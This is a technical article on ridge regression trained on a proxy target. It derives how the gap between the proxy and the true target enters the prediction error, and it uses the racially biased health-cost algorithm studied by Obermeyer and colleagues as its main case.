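# Training on a proxy target in high-dimensional regression: bias, variance and misalignment

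## Regression with a stand-in target: the setting and the terms

People often train a statistical model on one quantity and use it to predict another. The outcome they care about may take months to arrive, happen too rarely or cost too much to measure, so they train on something easier to record. The *true target* is the quantity the model should predict. The *proxy target* is the quantity that supplies the training labels. Medical researchers were the first to study such stand-ins, which they called surrogate endpoints, and technology companies now use them routinely. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe six applications at Meta, including one where a scam classifier's output stands in for slow human review. In two of the six, every candidate proxy failed their checks, which kept a personalization model trained on biased outcomes out of use. They also warn that estimates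 from a proxy can be systematically wrong even when it correlates strongly with the true outcome.

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which one can calculate how far a model trained on a proxy target will be from the true target. This error has more terms than the textbook decomposition of prediction error, and one of them can be positive or negative. As a result, more proxy data or a stronger penalty can move the model either closer to the true target or further from it.

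### The model and its error

Each example has $p$ features, collected in a vector $x$ with mean zero. The features' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum $x^\top b$, and the weights $b$ are its coefficients. The proxy label follows the rule $y = x^\top\beta_P + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The true target follows a rule of the same form with coefficients $\beta_T$. The analyst has $n$ examples with proxy labels and none with true labels.

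Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest average squared error on the training examples. Ridge regression adds a charge for long coefficient vectors:

$$\hat\beta_\lambda = \arg\min_b \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i^\top b)^2 + \lambda \|b\|^2 .$$

A larger penalty $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients toward zero. That steadies the fit, at the price of predictions that vary too little.

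When there are more features than examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training labels exactly, including the noise. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, ridge regression converges to the shortest of them, the *minimum-norm interpolator*. Gradient descent (repeated small steps that lower the training error) reaches the same vector if it starts from zero, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. In some training regimes, very large neural networks can behave almost linearly in their parameters, so theorists use this interpolator as a simple model of systems that fit their training data perfectly.

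The yardstick throughout is *excess risk*: the expected squared error on the true target, minus the error that no predictor could avoid. For fitted coefficients $\hat\beta$ it equals

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta_T\|_\Sigma^2 = (\hat\beta-\beta_T)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\beta-\beta_T).$$

The covariance appears because an error in a coefficient increases the prediction error more when its feature varies more. A coefficient that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the mean squared prediction error if its feature has variance 1, and adds 1 if the variance is 4.

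Suppose we redraw the training sample many times and refit the model each time. *Variance* is the error that comes from the fits scattering around their average. *Bias* is the error that comes from the average fit differing from the function we compare it with, which can be either the proxy or the true target. A method can therefore have no bias relative to the proxy but a large bias relative to the true target. Its variance is the same in both comparisons because it depends only on the fits.

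### Splitting the error on the true target

Write $\delta = \beta_T - \beta_P$ for the *target gap*. The fitted coefficients miss the true ones by

$$\hat\beta - \beta_T = (\hat\beta - \beta_P) - \delta,$$

which is their error on the proxy minus the target gap. Squaring, with $\Sigma$ as the weight, gives the identity on which everything else rests:

$$\underbrace{\|\hat\beta - \beta_T\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{excess risk}} = \underbrace{\|\hat\beta - \beta_P\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{error on the proxy}} + \underbrace{\|\delta\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{misalignment floor}} \; \underbrace{-\,2(\hat\beta-\beta_P)^\top\Sigma\,\delta}_{\text{target-alignment term}} .$$

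An analyst can estimate the error on the proxy by holding back some of the proxy labels. The *misalignment floor* is the error on the true target that remains once the model has learned the proxy perfectly, so more proxy data does not change it. The *target-alignment term* is negative when the model's mistakes on the proxy happen to point toward the true target, and positive when they point away from it.

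Papers use different names for this cross term. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, use "target alignment" for a closely related term, a product of the fitted and the true coefficients. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, call theirs "regression shift bias".

A small example shows how much the sign matters. It has two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and proxy coefficients $\beta_P = (2, 1)$. The fitted coefficients are half as large, $\hat\beta = (1, 0.5)$, so the error on the proxy is $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$.

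Let the true coefficients be $\beta_T = (1, 1)$, so that the proxy exaggerates the importance of the first feature and $\delta = (-1, 0)$. The floor is 1, and the target-alignment term is $-2\,[(-1)(-1) + (-0.5)(0)] = -2$. The excess risk is therefore $1.25 + 1 - 2 = 0.25$, which matches the direct calculation $(1-1)^2 + (0.5-1)^2 = 0.25$. A model that had learned the proxy perfectly would have an excess risk of 1, four times as large. The half-strength fit does better here because it happens to undo part of the proxy's exaggeration.

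If the true coefficients are instead $\beta_T = (3, 1)$, the proxy understates the first coefficient and $\delta = (1, 0)$. The floor is still 1 and the error on the proxy is still 1.25, but the target-alignment term is now $+2$, so the excess risk is 4.25. The excess risks in the two cases differ by a factor of 17, even though the gaps are the same size and an analyst cannot use the proxy data to tell which case applies.

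There is a limit to how far the cross term can go. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most twice the square root of the error on the proxy times the floor. Writing $E$ for the error on the proxy and $F$ for the floor,

$$(\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{F})^2 \;\le\; \text{excess risk} \;\le\; (\sqrt{E} + \sqrt{F})^2 .$$

In the example, these limits are about 0.01 and 4.49. The bound also implies that if the error on the proxy goes to zero, the target-alignment term does too.

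Averaging the identity over training samples splits the error on the proxy into bias relative to the proxy plus variance. The target-alignment term is linear in $\hat\beta$, so its average depends only on the average fit. Noise in the fit therefore has no effect on this term on average. Systematic error does, and in ridge regression that error is shrinkage toward zero. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) instead measures bias against the true target, so its bias already includes the floor and the cross term. The variance is the same under both definitions and does not depend on the target gap.

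### Few features, plenty of data

The classical setting fixes $p$ and lets $n$ grow. With 10 features and 1,000 examples, the variance of ordinary least squares is about one percent of the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and it falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Ordinary least squares has no bias relative to the proxy, so the target-alignment term is zero on average at any sample size large enough for a unique fit. A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients, but the best penalty goes to zero as $n$ grows, and so does the shrinkage. Nguyen and colleagues state that with unlimited data and a vanishing penalty, the risk is exactly $\|\delta\|_\Sigma^2$.

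In this setting, it makes sense to collect proxy labels until the variance is negligible and then stop, because only a better proxy can lower the error any further. With enough data, the half-strength fit in the example would have moved to $(2, 1)$ and its excess risk to 1, in both versions of the example.

### When the features keep pace with the data

Many problems lack such a surplus of data. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, give the example of sorting documents by how often each word of a dictionary appears in them, where features far outnumber documents and ridge methods still work well. To study such problems, theorists let $p$ and $n$ grow together while holding the *aspect ratio*, $\varphi = p/n$, fixed. At $\varphi = 2$ there are two features for every training example, however large the dataset. Collecting more data for a given problem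 lowers $\varphi$.

What changes is that shrinkage no longer goes away. Consider the minimum-norm interpolator when $\varphi > 1$. The $n$ training examples span only $n$ of the $p$ directions in feature space, and the interpolator has no component in the directions they miss. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the examples capture on average a fraction $n/p$ of the proxy coefficients, so the average fit is $\beta_P/\varphi$. At $\varphi = 2$ that is the half-strength fit of the example, produced with no penalty at all. Going from a thousand examples to a million doesn't help if the features go from two thousand to two million. With every feature at variance 1, the average target-alignment term is

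$$2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\varphi}\right)\beta_P^\top \delta ,$$

a fixed quantity that is negative when the gap opposes the proxy coefficients and positive when it extends them.

Below $\varphi = 1$, ordinary least squares still has no shrinkage on average. But its variance is large when $\varphi$ is near 1, so a sensible analyst adds a penalty, which reintroduces shrinkage. Dobriban and Wager calculate the penalty that gives the best predictions of the training target when many small coefficients are random and the noise has variance 1. It is $\varphi/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha^2$ is the expected squared length of the coefficient vector. This penalty goes to zero in the classical limit, where $\varphi$ goes to zero, but stays constant when $\varphi$ is fixed.

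The *effective ridge*, $\mu$, is a single number for the total shrinkage a ridge fit undergoes, combining the penalty the analyst chose with a further part caused by limited data. Patil and colleagues describe it as regularisation that the data induce by themselves. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, call it a "renormalized" ridge, a term from physics. Their average fit keeps a fraction $s/(s+\mu)$ of the proxy coefficient along a direction in which the features have variance $s$. With $\mu = 1$, a direction of variance 9 keeps 90 percent of its coefficient, while a direction of variance 0.1 keeps about 9 percent. The model picks up strong directions early and weak ones late, so the directions in which the proxy is wrong matter a good deal. For uncorrelated features of variance 1 and no penalty, $\mu$ is zero up to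 $\varphi = 1$ and equals $\varphi - 1$ beyond it. In the exact error formula for ridge regression, every part except the floor depends on $\mu$.

### Double descent

The same setting produces a curve that looks strange at first. Keep the features uncorrelated with variance 1, and train without a penalty. Hastie and colleagues prove that the error on the training target approaches

$$\begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\varphi}{1-\varphi} & \text{for } \varphi < 1, \\[2ex] \|\beta_P\|^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\varphi}\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\varphi-1} & \text{for } \varphi > 1. \end{cases}$$

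With $\|\beta_P\|^2 = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the error is 1 at $\varphi = 0.5$ and 9 at $\varphi = 0.9$. It is infinite at $\varphi = 1$, then falls to about 10.5 at $\varphi = 1.1$ and 3.5 at $\varphi = 2$. This second fall is *double descent*. In this simple case, the error then rises slowly toward 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero, and the lowest errors are all below $\varphi = 1$. The peak comes from variance. When $p$ and $n$ are nearly equal, there is little choice among the coefficient vectors that fit, and fitting every noisy label requires very large coefficients. With more features, the model can fit the labels using more coefficients, each of them smaller. In a simulation in *Ridge Regularization* (2020), a ridge fit with a well-chosen penalty has no peak and a fairly flat error curve. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tune the penalty before they ask whether more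 data can hurt, so that any harm they find is not double descent.

Papers differ in how they divide this error between bias and variance. At $\varphi = 2$, the first part of the formula contributes 2.5. Hastie and colleagues count all of it as bias because they hold the training features fixed and average only over the label noise. Atanasov and colleagues also average over the features, so they count 1.25 as bias and the other 1.25 as variance from the random draw of training examples.

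### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An interpolator fits the noise in its training labels along with the signal, and how much this harms its predictions varies widely. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort methods by what happens to their risk as $n$ goes to infinity. Overfitting is *benign* if the risk falls to the lowest achievable level, *tempered* if it settles at a finite level above that, and, in regression, *catastrophic* if it grows without limit. Predicting from the single nearest training example is tempered, and regression with exactly as many features as examples is catastrophic. They also trained an image network to fit photographs of animals and vehicles perfectly, after flipping some of the labels. Its overfitting was tempered, with test error settling above the optimum as the training set grew. *What Interpolators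 Store and What They Express* (2026) adds that one cannot tell benign from tempered by what a model has memorised, because both kinds store all the noise and differ only in their predictions at new inputs.

Li and Sonthalia use the same three words for a different limit. They first let $p$ and $n$ grow at a fixed $\varphi$, then send $\varphi$ to infinity, so that data become scarcer relative to features. By their definition, the equal-variance example above is tempered because its excess risk tends to 5. The meaning of "overfits benignly" therefore depends on which quantity goes to infinity.

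If a method is benign on the proxy, its error on the proxy goes to zero, the target-alignment term also goes to zero, and the excess risk on the true target converges to the floor. Overfitting that is benign on the proxy is therefore only tempered on the true target, unless the gap is zero.

### Four problems that look alike

A model that does badly on its true target may suffer from any of several faults, and the remedies differ.

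*Label noise* is the random part $\varepsilon$ of the training label, the variation that remains among examples with identical features. It averages out over many examples, so it raises the variance of the estimate but does not change $\beta_P$. Some label errors are not noise in this sense. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a human annotation as a joint product of the property being measured and of cognitive, contextual and social influences on the annotator. If annotators judge long texts more harshly than short ones, collecting more annotations will not remove this error, because it is part of the coefficient on length and therefore of $\delta$.

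Statisticians call a model class that is too small for its target *misspecified*. Hastie and colleagues study a response that depends on more features than the regression includes. Some error then remains even with unlimited data, much as it does with a proxy target, but adding features can remove it. With a proxy target, the remaining error comes from the labels, so training still moves the estimate toward $\beta_P$ even if the model class contains $\beta_T$ exactly.

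*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between features and outcome stays the same. It can occur when a model is trained on one population and used on another, where it may be applied to feature values that were rare in training. In the linear model, $\Sigma$ changes but the coefficients stay fixed. There is no target gap, and with few features and plenty of data the error still goes to zero.

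The remaining possibility is that the relation between input and output changes while the inputs stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues call this concept shift, and note that some authors use that phrase for any change of distribution. Patil and colleagues call it regression shift and include changes in the noise level. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, call it model shift. Training on a proxy target is an example of this kind of shift. The papers mostly describe training data from one setting and test data from another, whereas with a proxy the people and their features can be the same and only the label records something else. The algebra is identical in the two cases, with $\beta_P$ as the coefficients in training and $\beta_T$ as the coefficients in use, so theorems about concept shift also apply to proxies.

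Only Li and Sonthalia depart from the usual vocabulary. They call a target "misspecified" when it puts different weights on the dominant direction in the data and on the rest. They use "covariate shift" for a change in those weights between training and test, which is usually called a concept shift.

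## Health costs used in place of health needs

Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product with access to its inputs, scores and training objective. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year.

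The study covers primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. Their data span about 100,000 patient-years, each covering one patient for one calendar year. The algorithm uses the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Patients who score above the 97th percentile qualify for the program automatically. For those above the 55th, the primary care doctor receives background information and decides whether the patient would benefit.

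### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues measured need mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was supposed to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher.

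To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a program without the gap. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because the swaps rely on conditions recorded during the year being predicted, which would not be available to any model in advance.

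### Why the check on costs found nothing

The algorithm's cost predictions were roughly calibrated for both Black and white patients, which means that patients with the same score had about the same average costs whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of \$5,147 and white patients \$4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were \$35,541 and \$34,059.

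The problem arose because Black patients cost on average \$1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport, time off work or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Black patients had lower costs from specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis.

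A linear model with invented numbers shows how predictions can be right about cost but wrong about need. Let the first feature measure illness and the second measure how easily a patient gets care, both with variance 1 and uncorrelated. Cost depends on both, with $\beta_P = (1, 0.5)$, and need depends only on illness, with $\beta_T = (1, 0)$. The target gap is $\delta = (0, -0.5)$ and the misalignment floor is 0.25. A patient with good access to care, $(1.5, 1)$, and a patient with poor access, $(2.5, -1)$, both have a predicted cost of 2. That prediction is right on average for both, but the first patient's need is 1.5 and the second's is 2.5.

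The model contains no variable for race, but if one group has worse access to care on average, its members will be sicker than other patients with the same score. The real algorithm had no single feature for access, but past spending and past procedures reflect both how ill people were and how much care they managed to get. The algorithm's good calibration on cost is a sign that its features carried information about access. If the features had reflected only illness, equally sick Black and white patients would have received equal scores, and Black patients would have cost less than predicted.

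Testing on held-out cost data cannot reveal such a gap. The test error is the error on the proxy plus label noise, and neither depends on $\beta_T$, so the result would be the same whether need matched cost perfectly or was unrelated to it. Computing the error separately by race doesn't reveal the gap either, as long as the outcome is still cost.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity evaluation would have accepted cost as a label. That seems too strong, because comparing a measure with other evidence of what it represents is a fairly ordinary validity check, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem that way. But this check requires data on illness as well as cost.

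A program that picks the top 3 percent uses only the order of the scores, so some target gaps would not have changed who got help. If $\beta_T$ were 1.5 times $\beta_P$, the floor would be positive, but the program would still enrol exactly the same people. The gap did harm here because it involved features related to access, and so moved some patients ahead of sicker ones.

### Three labels, three sets of patients

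Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on a random two-thirds of the data. The predictors differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. None of them used race. The table describes the patients in the remaining third of the data whom each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give the percentage of all costs or conditions that these patients account for.

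| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Each predictor does best on its own label but has some value for the others. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions reduces the share of total costs captured by the group by 4.4 percentage points, raises the share of conditions captured by 4.3 points, and barely changes the share of avoidable costs captured. The Black share of the group nearly doubles. Someone choosing among the three labels on overall predictive performance could reasonably have found the choice close and taken the easiest label to get.

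The new cost predictor also selected a smaller share of Black patients than the commercial algorithm, 14.1 percent compared with 17.7 percent. The researchers fitted it to this hospital's own spending, whereas the commercial algorithm used national data. The new predictor may therefore have learned the local proxy better, though the two models could differ in other ways.

Doctors could correct the scores, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if the same number of patients had been drawn at random from each band of scores, and 26.9 percent if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen within each band.

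The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company kept the sample, features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. In the linear model, a blend helps because it shrinks the target gap. If a fraction $w$ of the label is the true target and the rest is the proxy, both on the same scale, the gap falls to $(1-w)\delta$ and the floor to $(1-w)^2$ times its old size, so an even blend removes three-quarters of the floor.

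### Later work on the same data

The original records are confidential, but Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version, which other researchers have used repeatedly. These researchers' results describe the synthetic data and may not hold exactly for the real patients.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of the label. They trained two linear models with the same features and the same kind of penalty, one on cost and one on the number of chronic conditions, and converted both predictions to a number of conditions. Both models underestimated illness more for Black patients than for white patients. This gap was 0.13 conditions with the health label and 0.47 conditions larger with the cost label. The cost-trained model also overestimated the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women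 than for men. The health-trained model did not have this gap, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

After the same conversion, the commercial score itself was almost exactly right on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and too high for the healthier groups. Black patients did worse for two reasons. About half of their patient-years fell into the underestimated group, compared with a third of white patient-years, and within that group the score underestimated Black patients by 0.61 conditions more than white patients.

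What if cost is the only label available? Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that removing features can help. Their theorem takes a simple form in a linear model with plenty of data. Suppose an extra feature has coefficient $c_P$ for the proxy and $c_T$ for the true target, and let $v$ be the variance in it that the other features do not explain. Adding it changes the error on the true target by

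$$v\left[(c_P - c_T)^2 - c_T^2\right].$$

Including the feature adds $(c_P - c_T)^2 v$ to the error on the true target, while leaving it out adds $c_T^2 v$. Including it therefore lowers that error only if $c_T$ has the same sign as $c_P$ and is more than half as large. With $c_P = 1$ and $c_T = 0.3$, adding the feature lowers the error on the proxy by $v$ but raises the error on the true target by $0.4v$. In the invented example above, dropping the access feature would remove the floor.

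One model trained on cost used all 150 available predictors, and another used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic variables. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also enrolled more Black patients. But $c_T$ is unknown without true labels, so an analyst who lacks them must assume which features matter for need.

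*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare labels before training a full model. The method takes a small sample with equal numbers of Black and white patients, here 1,024 people, and estimates how many examples a small neural network would need to learn the structure of each group's data. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the estimates for the two groups differed by a factor of about 1.4. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The result supports the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had favoured, using 3 percent of the data. But the method measures only whether the selected groups resemble each other, so a label could pass the test even if it missed the health needs of both groups.

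### The case for cost, and the problem with measuring need

Cost is a defensible label because insurers record it for everyone they cover and one purpose of the programs is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable. They note that the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and that non-profit hospitals and government agencies build similar tools. But they also point out that the programs save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while raising spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost may therefore be a better label than total cost, even when the goal is to save money.

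The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition is counted only if someone diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) adds that recorded diagnoses also reflect clinicians' judgement and resources. The $\beta_T$ of this study is therefore only an approximation. If Black patients' conditions went undiagnosed more often, the real difference in illness was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their need. This weakens any claim that the new label is correct, but it is a weak defence of using cost, which is further from need and depends more directly on access.

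*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that could be measured but usually aren't, such as detailed assessments of health needs. A hospital could pay for these assessments for some of its patients and use existing estimators to combine the few true labels with many proxy ones.

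Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, assumes that the ideal target is unobservable and every usable outcome is a proxy. Her test checks whether a model predicts each acceptable outcome better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. On admissions data, the model she tested passed for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. The test can detect a model that has mostly learned to recognise a group, but it would not necessarily have flagged the care-management algorithm. If the analyst lists cost as an acceptable outcome, a model that predicts cost well and race poorly will pass.

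The right label also depends on the decision. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) observes that predicted spending can help an insurer set prices and reserves but still be a poor way to choose patients who would benefit from more care. In pricing, cost is the true target, so using it as the label creates no gap. In care management, even a perfect measure of need might not be enough, because the health systems assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. Someone with six well-controlled conditions may gain less from an extra nurse than someone with two conditions and no regular doctor.

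## Ridge regression with shifted coefficients: the exact error formula

The hospital researchers could measure the effect of the cost label because they also had records of illness. In the linear model, we can calculate the error for any pair of proxy and true target, even when there are as many features as examples. Patil and colleagues proved the formula for ridge regression when the training labels follow one set of coefficients, which we call $\beta_P$, and the test outcomes follow another, $\beta_T$. Their result also allows the distribution of the features to change between training and use, but with a proxy target it usually stays the same, and so does $\Sigma$.

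The theorem's assumptions are fairly weak. The features must be linear combinations of independent variables whose tails are not too heavy, and no direction may have a variance that tends to zero or infinity as $n$ and $p$ grow. The outcomes may depend nonlinearly on the features, in which case $\beta_P$ and $\beta_T$ are the coefficients of the best linear approximations, and the approximation error counts as noise. The formula is exact in the limit where $n$ and $p$ go to infinity with $\varphi$ fixed, both for almost every training sample and for the average over samples.

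### The effective ridge

The effective ridge $\mu$ combines the chosen penalty with the shrinkage that limited data cause. Let $s_1, \dots, s_p$ be the variances of the features along the principal directions of $\Sigma$, which are uncorrelated with one another. Then $\mu$ solves

$$\mu = \lambda + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{\mu\, s_j}{s_j+\mu} .$$

Since $\mu$ appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point equation. For a positive penalty, one can solve it by starting from a positive guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with each new value until it converges.

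A weak direction, with variance far below $\mu$, adds about $s_j/n$ to the sum, while a direction with variance far above $\mu$ adds only about $\mu/n$. Thousands of weak directions can therefore add a lot together. For example, with 100 training examples, 5 directions of variance 10 and 2,000 directions of variance 0.05, the weak directions have a total variance of 100, or 1 per training example. The solution with no penalty is then $\mu \approx 1.0$.

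Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) give a concrete example of this hidden penalty in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*. They add many random, low-variance features to a dataset and compute the minimum-norm interpolator. They prove that as the number of added features grows, the coefficients on the original features converge to those of an ordinary ridge fit. In the scaling used here, the equivalent penalty is the total variance of the added features divided by $n$, which is also what the weak directions contribute to $\mu$.

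### The four parts

The formula needs one more quantity, which determines how strongly the fit reacts to the particular training sample:

$$v = \frac{d}{1-d}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j+\mu}\right)^2 .$$

The sum in $d$ counts the directions that the model fits, giving less weight to those it fits only partly. When $d$ is close to 1, the model fits nearly as many directions as it has examples, and $v$ becomes very large, which produces the peak in the double-descent curve.

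The excess risk on the true target is then

$$\underbrace{(1+v)\,\mu^2\,\beta_P^\top \Sigma(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-2}\beta_P}_{\text{bias relative to the proxy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sigma^2 v}_{\text{variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\mu\,\beta_P^\top(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\delta}_{\text{target-alignment term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta}_{\text{misalignment floor}} .$$

The bias and variance add up to the error on the proxy, and they are the same as they would be if the proxy were the true target. Patil and colleagues hold the training features fixed when they define bias, so their bias term includes the factor $1+v$, which reflects the random draw of those features.

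If the inputs and label noise stay the same, the variance is $\sigma^2 v$ whether the true target equals the proxy or is its exact opposite. The stability of the fit is therefore no evidence of whether the proxy is good. Choosing a different proxy can still change the variance, because $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels used for training.

### Where the alignment term comes from

Collect the training features in a matrix $X$ with one row per example, and let $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$ be the covariance in the sample. The ridge solution is

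$$\hat\beta = (\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\frac{X^\top y}{n} .$$

Substituting the proxy labels $y = X\beta_P + \varepsilon$ and subtracting $\beta_P$ gives

$$\hat\beta - \beta_P = -\lambda(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\beta_P + (\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\frac{X^\top\varepsilon}{n} .$$

The second part comes from label noise and has mean zero. The first part is what shrinkage removes from the proxy coefficients, but it still depends on the sample through $\hat\Sigma$. Random matrix theory supplies the step that makes it predictable. In a large problem, one can replace the sample covariance by the true one, provided that one also replaces the penalty $\lambda$ by the effective ridge:

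$$\lambda(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1} \;\longrightarrow\; \mu(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1} .$$

The arrow means that the two matrices give the same answer in expressions like the one needed here. They are not equal entry by entry. The average error on the proxy is therefore $-\mu(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\beta_P$, and the average fit is

$$\beta_P - \mu(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\beta_P = \Sigma(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\beta_P .$$

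The alignment term in the basic identity is $-2(\hat\beta-\beta_P)^\top\Sigma\,\delta$. Replacing $\hat\beta-\beta_P$ with its average, $-\mu(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\beta_P$, gives $2\mu\,\beta_P^\top(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\delta$.

The bias term is harder to derive because it contains the random matrix $(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$ twice. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average, and the factor $1+v$ accounts for the difference. The alignment term doesn't require this correction because it is linear in the fit.

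In principal directions, the alignment term is a simple sum:

$$2\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\mu\, s_j}{s_j+\mu}\,\beta_{P,j}\,\delta_j .$$

A direction contributes to the alignment term only if the proxy has a nonzero coefficient there, which the penalty shrinks, and that coefficient differs from the true target's. If the true target depends on a direction that the proxy ignores, the omission raises the error floor but does not change the alignment term.

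### A worked example

Let the features be uncorrelated with variance 1, so that $\Sigma = I$. Let $\beta_P$ and $\beta_T$ be unit vectors with cosine 0.8 between them. Suppose there are as many features as examples, so that $\varphi = 1$, and let the noise variance be $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the penalty $\lambda = 1$.

The equation for the effective ridge becomes

$$\mu = 1 + \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu^2 - \mu - 1 = 0,$$

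so $\mu \approx 1.618$. The average fit is $\beta_P/(1+\mu) \approx 0.382\,\beta_P$. From $d = 1/(1+\mu)^2 \approx 0.146$ it follows that $v \approx 0.171$.

The squared shrinkage is $0.618^2 \approx 0.382$, and multiplying it by $1+v$ gives a bias of 0.447. The variance is $\sigma^2 v \approx 0.171$. The gap satisfies $\beta_P^\top\delta = 0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, so the alignment term is $2 \times 0.618 \times (-0.2) \approx -0.247$. The floor is $\|\delta\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$. The excess risk is

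$$0.447 + 0.171 - 0.247 + 0.4 \approx 0.771 .$$

Someone who simply added the floor to the error on the proxy would have expected 1.018.

The alignment term is negative because shrinking the model toward zero also shrinks the proxy's mistake. The true coefficients are the sum of $0.8\,\beta_P$ and a perpendicular part of length 0.6. The proxy is therefore too long along its own direction, and shrinking it helps until it reaches $0.8\,\beta_P$. This fit shrinks much further than that, so its total error is still well above the floor. The perpendicular part contributes $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the floor. A ridge penalty cannot reduce this contribution, because with these features the average fit is always a multiple of $\beta_P$.

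When $\Sigma = I$, the alignment term is negative if $\beta_T$ and $\beta_P$ have equal length but are not identical. The term is positive only if the true coefficients $\beta_T$ extend further along $\beta_P$ than $\beta_P$ itself does. If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.8, $\beta_T$ must be more than 1.25 times as long as $\beta_P$.

### Choosing the penalty for the true target

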